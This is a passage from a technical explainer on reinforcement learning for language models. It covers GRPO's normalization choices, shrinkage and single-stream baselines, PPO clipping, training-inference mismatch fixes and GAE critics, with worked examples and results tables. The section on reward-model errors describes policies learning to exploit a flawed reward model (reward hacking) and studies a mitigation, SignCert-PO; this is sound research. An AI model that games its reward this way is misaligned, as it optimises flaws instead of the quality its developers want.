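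$$r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j = \frac{G-1}{G}\,r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{G-1}{G}\Big(r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j\Big).$$

The result is the RLOO advantage times $(G-1)/G$, a factor of 0.875 for a group of eight. A slightly larger learning rate makes up for this factor. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses the same identity in reverse, as a convenient way to compute RLOO with one shared baseline.

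### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation has larger effects. If one of eight responses succeeds, with a reward of 1, and the others get 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The success then gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four of the eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy, which it calls a difficulty bias. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), still subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

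If $p$ is the policy's success rate on a prompt, the average gradient without the division is proportional to $\nabla_\theta p$. With the division, in a large group, it becomes

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

So GRPO maximizes a different function of the success rate, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out. Under this function, a small improvement at $p = 0.01$ counts five times as much as the same improvement at $p = 0.5$. Both functions are highest when the policy solves every prompt, so the two methods differ in which prompts they favor during training. This is a bias only if the trainer wants to maximize the plain success rate.

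Dividing by the standard deviation gives lopsided groups more relative weight, but an evenly split group still has more in total. In a group of eight responses, the absolute advantages add up to 5.3 for a 7–1 split and 8 for an even one. Without the division, the sums are 1.75 and 4, so dividing raises the lopsided group's total from 44 to 66 percent of the even group's. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that GRPO gives its strongest weight to prompts that are almost decided. This is true of the single unusual response in a 7–1 split, but not of the group as a whole.

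With a preference reward model, dividing by the group's standard deviation also discards how strongly people would prefer one response to another. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 95 percent of judges would prefer the best response to the worst in the first group, but only 51 percent would in the second. GRPO updates the policy equally strongly in both cases, although the differences in the second group may be only reward-model error.

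Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size. They prove that a prompt's expected reward, as a function of the weights, has less curvature when the rewards for that prompt vary less. Larger steps are therefore safe on such a prompt, and dividing by a small standard deviation produces them. Their convergence guarantee for GRPO is better than the one for plain REINFORCE if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, stays below 0.4. (The maximum for rewards of 0 and 1 is 0.5.) The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question, and no interference between the gradients of different prompts.

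In their experiments on mathematics questions, the division improved a model with 1.5 billion weights, mainly in the middle of training, when the prompts differed most in reward variance. They found no statistically significant difference for a model with 7 billion weights. Zeng and colleagues leave the division out of their experiments, following the recommendation of a large empirical study. All of this evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards.

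### Overconfidence on uncertain outcomes

The division clearly harms training when the reward depends on chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Stating the true probability maximizes this reward on average, but GRPO made the models far too confident.

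Suppose, for example, that the outcome is "yes" 80 percent of the time, and that half of the responses in a group state a probability of 0.80 and half state 0.99. The reward for stating 0.99 is higher by 0.21 if the outcome is "yes" and lower by 3.00 if it is "no", so on average it is lower by 0.43 ($0.8 \times 0.21 - 0.2 \times 3.00 = -0.43$). But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which makes the small gain and the large penalty equal in size. The overconfident answer then has an advantage of +1 after a "yes" and −1 after a "no". Its average advantage is $0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$, so training makes it more likely.

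Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO pushed predictions to the lowest or highest available probability in a synthetic test with 20 categories of question. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.24 for GRPO and at most 0.005 for RLOO, PPO, and GRPO without the division. They then trained the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, and the gap was 0.29 for GRPO and at most 0.04 for the others. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions was nearly the same for all four methods, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

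A reward model that always gives the same response the same score doesn't create this problem. But human preferences are uncertain outcomes too, and Bereket and Leskovec list preference modeling among the tasks their result concerns. Their result is relevant to anyone who uses GRPO to train a model to predict how likely people are to prefer a response.

### Dividing by the length

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also criticizes length normalization. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Making a wrong answer longer therefore reduces the penalty on each token. Among correct answers, short ones are reinforced more strongly per token.

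Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. In a test with a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model and mathematics questions, GRPO's responses kept getting longer even after the reward had stopped improving much. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. Researchers had often taken growing responses as a sign that a model was learning to reason, but the loss probably caused some of that growth. The same study found that five popular open-source implementations of PPO also divide by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't include this step.

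### Baselines from fewer samples

Generating responses is expensive, so groups are often small. Zeng and colleagues note that even industrial training runs often use 16 or fewer responses per prompt. Their shrinkage baseline improves on a noisy group mean by moving it toward the average reward of the other prompts in the batch:

$$b = (1-\lambda)\,(\text{leave-one-out mean of the group}) + \lambda\,(\text{mean of the other prompts}).$$

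The best $\lambda$ is close to $v/(v+s)$, where $v$ is the sampling variance of the leave-one-out mean and $s$ is the variance of the true mean rewards across prompts. For each prompt, the method estimates both from the other prompts in the batch, so the gradient stays unbiased.

Suppose that the average reward is 0.4, the reward variance within a prompt averages 0.18, and $s = 0.06$. With four responses per prompt, $v = 0.18/3 = 0.06$ and $\lambda$ is about 0.5. If the other three responses to a prompt all fail, the baseline for the fourth is about 0.2 instead of 0. This adjustment halves the baseline's average squared error, from 0.06 to 0.03, but reduces the average squared advantage only from 0.24 to 0.21. With 16 responses, $v$ is 0.012 and $\lambda$ is about 0.16, so the gain is smaller. Zeng and colleagues found consistent improvements over RLOO on mathematics with three Qwen models,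 using 64 questions per batch and four responses per question.

They tested only verifiable rewards, whose zero point is the same for every prompt. The arbitrary constants in a preference reward model would probably make $s$ larger and $\lambda$ smaller, so the method would behave much like RLOO.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) samples one response per prompt instead of a group. Its baseline is a running estimate of each prompt's success rate, computed from a count of successes and a count of failures. The older counts lose weight as the policy changes. Suppose a prompt has counts of 2 successes and 6 failures, for an estimate of 0.25, and the policy now succeeds. The advantage is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, using the estimate from before the new result to avoid bias. If the policy has changed enough to halve the old counts, they become 1 and 3, the success raises the first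 to 2, and the new estimate is $2/5 = 0.4$.

The method also standardizes advantages across the whole batch and samples uncertain prompts more often. Qwen3-8B trained with this method scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher on five difficult mathematics benchmarks than it did with GRPO. Training without groups can also be faster, because it doesn't have to wait for the slowest response in each group. That wait can be long when the model uses tools, and in a simulation of such tasks, training without groups was 4.35 times as fast. However, the running estimate is only useful if the same prompts come up repeatedly, and a preference reward would need a moving average of scores instead of the counts.

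### When the advantage has the wrong sign

These baselines reduce sampling noise but don't correct errors in the reward model. Some reward errors are fairly harmless. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) considers a checker that flips its verdict at random with probability $\epsilon$. The flips multiply the expected gradient by $1 - 2\epsilon$ and leave its direction unchanged. In a test with a 1-billion-weight model on school mathematics, flipping 10 percent of the verdicts had no measurable effect on reinforcement learning. A learned reward model, however, makes systematic errors, and the policy can learn to produce the responses that trigger them.

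One large reward-model error can distort the advantages of every response in a group. Suppose that four responses deserve scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the reward model gives the worst one a 10. The group mean rises from 1.5 to 4. Under GRPO, the advantage of the worst response changes from −1.34 to +1.70, and that of the best one from +1.34 to −0.28. Training then makes the worst response more likely and the other three less likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that GRPO's standardization gives such outliers too much influence. But removing the division by the standard deviation wouldn't correct any of the signs, and it would give the outlier an advantage of +6. With the division, no advantage in a group of four can exceed $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$.

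Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the assumption that wrong signs are often what causes reward hacking. They ask how much the reward model would have to change before a response's advantage flipped. The score is $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the response's vector, so the advantage without GRPO's division is $A_j = w\cdot(h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average vector. The smallest change to $w$ that brings this to zero has length

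$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the error to guard against. For example, if two responses both have an advantage of 0.5 but lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the group's average vector, their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.5. The multiplier is therefore lowest for responses that are unusual for their group but score only slightly above or below average, and it is negative for the most doubtful ones, which reverses their update.

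Ono and colleagues used a stronger model in place of human judges to measure true quality. This model labeled the preference data for a smaller reward model and later evaluated the trained policies against reference responses. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
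| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, a test of instruction following, Dr. GRPO made both policies worse than before training. In the Pythia 1B run, the share of wrong signs under Dr. GRPO grew during training, and the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell toward 50 percent, no better than guessing. Under SignCert-PO, that accuracy stayed around 60 percent. Larger groups didn't help Dr. GRPO, since more samples make the gradient estimate more precise but don't correct errors in the reward. Its win rate was 26.2 percent with 4 responses, 21.0 percent with 8 and 23.2 percent with 16.

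The gains were largest with small reward models and little preference data, and there was no gain in one of the six settings. Ono and colleagues also tuned every method using the stronger model's evaluations, which a developer with only the flawed reward model wouldn't have. When they made the KL penalty very small, the policy's true quality collapsed under both methods.

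## Reusing samples from an older policy (PPO and its successors)

The estimators described so far average over responses from the current policy. After one update, any responses left in the batch come from an older policy, and training on them without a correction gives a biased gradient.

Trainers use old responses anyway because generating text takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. In a strictly synchronous schedule, the machines that compute gradients sit idle while others generate responses. According to *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026), running both at once makes training two to three times as fast. Using each batch for several updates also means fewer responses have to be generated, but *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) tested up to 16 updates per batch and found that accuracy fell as the number rose.

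### The importance ratio

Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the responses. An average over the current policy can be rewritten as an average over $\mu$ by multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y|x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\rho(y)\,f(y)], \qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}.$$

The factor $\rho$ is the importance ratio. Replacing $f$ with the score-function estimator gives an unbiased gradient estimate from old samples if $\mu$ could have produced every response the current policy can produce.

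In the two-response example, suppose the policy chose A (reward 1) with probability 0.1 when it generated the samples and now chooses it with probability 0.2. The true gradient is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. The log-probability of A has a derivative of 0.8, and A makes up a tenth of the old samples, so the uncorrected estimate averages 0.08. Multiplying by the importance ratio of A, $0.2/0.1 = 2$, corrects the average to 0.16. But the variance of a single-sample estimate is then 0.23, compared with 0.10 for a sample from the current policy.

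Leaving out the ratio also makes the reward model's arbitrary zero point more harmful. On fresh samples, adding 100 to both rewards only makes the estimate noisier. On the old samples, it changes the estimate's average by $100 \times (0.1 \times 0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.2) = -10$, which pushes the policy away from the better response. This is bias, so more samples wouldn't remove it.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its importance ratio is the product of its token ratios. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000 if every token has a ratio of 1.01, and about 0.00004 if every token has a ratio of 0.99. A few responses can then dominate the average.

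Most methods therefore multiply each token's gradient by that token's own ratio, which corrects for the change in the token's probability given the text before it. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't correct for changes in how likely the policy is to write that earlier text, or in how it would continue the response. Using token ratios adds some bias but greatly reduces variance.

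### PPO's clipped surrogate

PPO also limits how much a token can gain from one batch. With $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})$ and an advantage $A_t$, which PPO computes with its critic, it maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. At the first update every ratio is 1, and since $\nabla_\theta \rho_t = \rho_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. In later updates, the gradient depends on the sign of the advantage and on whether the ratio is inside the range. In the table, $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $g$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability.

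| Advantage | Ratio | Value of the surrogate | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1, inside | 1.1 | $1.1\,g$ |
| +1 | 1.3, above | 1.2, a constant | 0 |
| +1 | 0.7, below | 0.7 | $0.7\,g$ |
| −1 | 0.9, inside | −0.9 | $-0.9\,g$ |
| −1 | 0.7, below | −0.8, a constant | 0 |
| −1 | 1.3, above | −1.3 | $-1.3\,g$ |

Inside the clipping range, the gradient is the ratio-weighted policy gradient, whether the advantage is positive or negative. Outside it, the gradient is zero if the token's probability has risen and the advantage is positive, or if the probability has fallen and the advantage is negative. Otherwise, the gradient remains and can bring the probability back.

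Clipping doesn't keep the ratio inside the range, because updates from other tokens can still move it out. Clipping also doesn't limit the gradient of a token with a negative advantage and a very large ratio, so the training library verl drops such a token when its ratio exceeds 3.

PPO's update is biased because clipped samples contribute zero gradient. In the two-response example with a baseline of 0.1, A supplies 0.144 of the true gradient of 0.16 and B supplies 0.016. A has a positive advantage and a ratio of 2, so PPO discards its contribution and keeps only a tenth of the gradient. Rare tokens reach the upper limit of 1.2 after smaller increases in probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 never does, because its ratio can't exceed 1.11.

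### How much clipping mattered for preferences

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues generated 512 responses at a time, split them into eight minibatches of 64, and made one pass through them with $\epsilon = 0.2$, so the policy was updated at most seven times between generating a response and training on it. They also mixed in gradients from pretraining text to protect the model's other abilities.

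With so few updates per batch, the ratios stay close to 1. In their own preference training with PPO, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss per batch on average, for every dataset and model. Removing clipping hardly changed the reward curves. They concluded that the training was nearly on-policy, so PPO's safeguards against large off-policy updates were mostly unnecessary.

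This result may not carry over to training that uses older samples. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), GRPO without the ratio and clipping was unstable on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics questions. A simple gate based on the likelihood of the samples limited the updates without using a ratio, and made training stable again with almost no loss of reward.

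### Why equal weights give unequal probabilities

PPO's ratio compares the probabilities that two sets of weights assign to the same token. In current systems, an inference engine generates the responses and a separate training program computes the gradients. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load identical weights, in which case the data are off-policy from the first update.

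One cause is rounding. Computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum affects the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format, where $(0.5+0.5)+2$ equals 3 but $0.5+(0.5+2)$ equals 2. The inference engine processes one new token at a time and the trainer processes the whole response at once, so their kernels (the small programs that run each operation on the GPU) often add the same numbers in different orders. Many developers also quantize the inference engine, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save time and memory, which adds error.

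Mixture-of-experts models can turn a tiny rounding difference into a large one. A router in these models sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found small, bounded differences in a model without experts. In the mixture-of-experts model, the differences were also small for most tokens but large for a few.

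Truncated sampling is the third cause. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.99, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If the trainer computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary, each token's ratio can be as low as 0.99, and multiplying that ratio over 1,000 tokens gives the 0.00004 calculated above. The ratio also can't correct for tokens that the sampler never draws.

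Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate these numerical differences from the effect of old weights. If $p_\theta$ is the trainer's probability for a token, $p_{\text{old}}$ is what the trainer would compute with the sampler's weights, and $q$ is the sampler's own probability, then

$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

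In their experiments with small Qwen models, an 8-bit sampler had a numerical discrepancy of about 0.02 per token throughout training. The policy lag of a sampler that kept its initial weights grew a hundredfold within 40 updates.

### Beam's asynchronous run

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a large run dealt with both problems. Beam is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights, 23 billion of which are active for any one token. Reflection trained one version of it on mathematics, code and work with software tools, using a method similar to GRPO and mostly checkable rewards. (A separate version learned from preference rewards.)

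The median response took about 12 minutes, but 2 percent took more than an hour. One training step in five included a response that had taken more than six hours. Reflection therefore kept training while responses were in progress and sent new weights to the inference engine after every update. A response could begin under one version of the policy and end under a later one, and the system recorded which version generated each token.

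On average, the sampled tokens were five versions old. The median KL divergence between sampler and trainer was $2.2\times10^{-4}$ nats per token (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). Immediately after a restart, when the sampler had the current weights, it was $8.7\times10^{-5}$, so roughly 40 percent of the usual divergence remained even without stale weights.

Even these small divergences rule out weighting whole responses. Over 10,000 tokens, a divergence of $2.2\times10^{-4}$ per token adds up to 2.2 nats. If the log-ratios were independent and normally distributed, a weighted batch of 1,000 such responses would carry about as much information as $1{,}000 \times e^{-4.4} \approx 12$ fresh ones.

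Reflection reduced the mismatch at its sources:

- The sampler recorded the nucleus it had used for each token, and the trainer rescaled its probabilities over the same set.
- The sampler also recorded the chosen experts, and the trainer reused them, a technique called routing replay. The router's own weights stayed frozen.
- Both programs used 32-bit numbers for the router, the final layer and the residual stream, which carries information between layers.

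The gradient's length stayed in a narrow range throughout the run, with a median of 0.0017 and a 99th percentile of 0.0030. Reflection didn't repeat the run with each fix removed in turn, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

Asynchronous training also affects comparisons within a group. The largest source of policy age in Beam's run was version differences between responses to the same prompt, so the group baseline compared responses from different policies. Reflection also discarded responses that missed a deadline. If slow responses differ in quality from fast ones, the remaining responses are a biased sample, which an importance ratio can't correct.

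### Why small mismatches add up

Marek and Ryabinin show how a slight but constant mismatch can make training collapse. Let $s$ be the gradient of a token's log-probability under the trainer, and let the sampler $q$ draw the token. Given the text so far, the average uncorrected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\text{Cov}_q(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

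Here $R$ is the reward or advantage, and the covariance measures which tokens lead to higher rewards. If the trainer and sampler assign the same probabilities, $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ is zero and so is the drift. Otherwise, the drift moves the trainer toward the sampler where the average advantage is positive and away from it where the average is negative, regardless of which token was better.

Subtracting a group's mean reward doesn't remove the drift. A group's advantages sum to zero over whole responses, but their average is positive after a promising opening and negative after a mistake. The drift compounds because the sampler regularly receives a copy of the trainer's weights and adds its own error again. Drifting toward a fixed sampler would be fairly harmless, since training would eventually settle there.

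### What each remedy does to the gradient

The exact token ratio removes the drift, but rare large ratios make the gradient very noisy. For one trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that the exact ratio raised the upper bound on the gradient's mean squared error more than twentyfold. Four widely used remedies limit the ratio in different ways.

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps the importance-sampling ratio. IcePop keeps the ratio if it lies within a set range and otherwise sets the token's gradient to zero. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a range of 0.5 to 5. CISPO, which the company MiniMax introduced in 2025, moves a ratio outside the range to the nearest limit and treats the result as a constant weight on the log-probability gradient. Every token with a nonzero advantage therefore still contributes, including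 those for which PPO's gradient would be zero.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s(y) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\Big)^{1/T}.$$

For 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.01, the geometric mean used by GSPO is 1.01, while the product of the ratios is about 21,000. The mean is not the true importance ratio, so the gradient estimate has some bias. *HISPO* (2026) explains that every token in the response gets this same factor. GSPO then applies PPO's clipping to the factor. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes this because, when the factor is outside the clipping range, clipping removes the gradients of all the response's tokens, even those whose own ratios are close to 1.

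Suppose a response has three tokens with ratios of 0.3, 1.5 and 6. The table shows the factor that multiplies each token's gradient, leaving out the advantage.

| Method | Ratio 0.3 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | 0.3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| IcePop, range 0.5–5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| CISPO, range 0.5–2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| GSPO, before clipping | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

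TIS and IcePop normally correct the mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer, while GSPO and CISPO replace how PPO handles changes in the weights. Developers can therefore combine a method from one group with a method from the other. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), for instance, used GSPO with TIS.

Yu and colleagues compared most of these methods by training three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks, over three training runs.

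| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

On the first model, IcePop scored 3.2 points higher than training without a correction, while GSPO erased the gain from training. On the largest model, all the corrections scored within about a point of one another, except Yu and colleagues' own method in the last row.

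Their method makes the cap depend on the token's probability. Suppose a token's odds relative to all other tokens are three times as high under the trainer as under the sampler. If the trainer's probability is 0.1, the ratio is 2.8, but if it is 0.9, the ratio is only 1.2. A fixed cap of 2 would therefore limit the first ratio but not the second, though the odds differ by the same factor in both cases. The calibrated cap is $1 + 2.3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trainer's probability, so it is 3.07 for the first token and 1.23 for the second.

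In MiniMax's own experiment with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in half as many training steps. Yu and colleagues didn't test CISPO, but when they added a lower limit to their own method to raise small weights, average accuracy on the first model fell from 34.8 to 6.0 percent. That result may not apply to CISPO, because they limited the ratio between the two programs, not CISPO's ratio.

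### Correcting rounding errors and stale weights

Capping or masking the ratio brings back part of the drift. Marek and Ryabinin remove it with score centering, which subtracts the sampler's average of $s$ from each token's $s$. In the two-response example with old samples, that average is $-0.1$. The centered gradient for A is $0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9$, and the average update is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change this average, so the drift is gone. The update still differs from the true gradient of 0.16 because the average is taken under the old policy.

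The correction needs the sampler's probabilities for tokens it didn't choose. Storing all of them for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes, so the researchers stored the 128 most probable tokens at each position and estimated the rest from the trainer.

They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, quantizing the sampler more and more coarsely. With an 8-bit sampler, training worked without any correction. At the coarsest setting, score centering reached 30 percent training accuracy, TIS reached 12 percent, and every other method ended below 5 percent. They chose such severe settings so that differences would appear in a short run, so milder quantization may cause trouble only in a much longer one.

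Li and colleagues tested the methods separately on rounding errors, with a sampler that used 8-bit numbers, and on stale weights, with a sampler that kept its initial weights throughout. They trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The untrained model scored 8.2 percent, and on-policy training reached 46.5 percent.

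| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| TIS | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| TIS with score centering | 46.0 | 32.0 |

PPO's clipping is meant to limit changes in the policy, but the version that failed with stale weights measured its ratio against the trainer's weights just before each batch. The ratio therefore left out the lag that had already built up between the sampler and the trainer. Marek and Ryabinin, by contrast, found that PPO coped with stale samples. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of reference weights, and say that clipping controls the lag if the ratio is measured against the sampler's weights.

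Even a good correction fails if the sampler falls too far behind the trainer. With a model of 1.7 billion weights, TIS began to depart from on-policy training at step 11, when the effective sample size (the number of fresh samples that would be as informative as the batch) fell below half the batch size. Li and colleagues therefore send the trainer's weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size drops below that threshold. This rule prevented the collapses that otherwise occurred with an extended version of score centering and clipping.

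In the newest comparison, Bai and colleagues limit the lag during training. They combine score centering with CISPO's two-sided limits on the ratio and add a KL penalty for moving away from the sampler. Their method had the best final score on all six tasks in which a model acts in several steps, such as shopping online or writing software. On AppWorld, a test of tool use, it scored 14.3 percent higher than score centering with or without capped ratios. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, also keeps the policy near the sampler, but fits log-ratios by regression and so needs no importance weights.

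The 2026 comparisons all used tasks with checkable outcomes. Drift depends on the average reward, not its source, so it should also affect asynchronous training on preferences. A learned reward model adds a further risk. When the policy finds a new way to exploit the model's errors, stale samples delay its appearance in the training data.

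## Spreading one score over a long response (when a critic helps)

RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage. If a model makes its only mistake at token 1,500 of 2,000, the 1,499 correct tokens before it receive the same penalty. PPO's critic predicts the reward at every position, so PPO can give these tokens different advantages. But the critic is a second large network, and its predictions can be wrong. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that a critic helps most when each update uses few responses and the task is long.

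### The critic and λ

Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction of the final reward just before the policy writes token $t$. The residual $\delta_t$ measures how much the token changed the outlook:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

With one reward $R$ at the end, $r_t$ is zero until the last token, where $r_t = R$ and there is no further estimate to add. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots, adds the later residuals with shrinking weights:

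$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The full formula also has a discount factor, which language-model trainers usually set to 1. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is only the immediate change in the critic's estimate. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving $R - V_t$, the observed reward minus a baseline. Using the critic's later estimates in place of the observed reward is called bootstrapping, and a lower $\lambda$ means more bootstrapping.

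Suppose a response of three tokens earns a reward of 1.

| Token | Critic's estimate before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the first token gets blame because the critic's estimate fell from 0.5 to 0.4, but with $\lambda = 1$ it gets credit because the response succeeded.

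Now suppose the critic is wrong about the first token, and the policy actually succeeds 70 percent of the time after writing it. If the starting estimate of 0.5 is right, the token's true advantage is 0.2. With $\lambda = 0$, every sample gives −0.1, which has the wrong sign, and a larger batch doesn't correct it. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is +0.5 seven times in ten and −0.5 otherwise. Its mean is the correct 0.2, but its standard deviation is 0.46. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance, because bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

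With a fixed $\lambda$ below 1, the last residual has less weight in the first token's advantage as the response gets longer. With $\lambda = 0.99$ and 1,000 tokens, that weight is about 0.00004, so the early tokens' advantages depend almost entirely on the critic's estimates. Length-adaptive GAE sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$ for a response of $H$ tokens, which keeps the weight near $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length. The weight is then about 0.00005 for $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$.

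### Alignment, noise and batch size

Common optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore the length of the gradient, so Wei and colleagues compare estimators by direction. An estimator's alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one. Its noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single-response estimate divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

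$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but can't raise the cosine above $c$. Bootstrapping usually lowers both $\nu$ and $c$, so it tends to help small batches and hurt large ones.

For illustration, give PPO an alignment of 0.9 and a noise scale of 100, and give GRPO 1 and 400. At a batch size of 16, the expected cosines are 0.33 for PPO and 0.20 for GRPO. At 4,096 they are 0.89 and 0.95. Let $k$ be the squared ratio of GRPO's alignment to PPO's, here $(1/0.9)^2 \approx 1.235$. Setting the two expected cosines equal and solving for the batch size shows that the curves cross at

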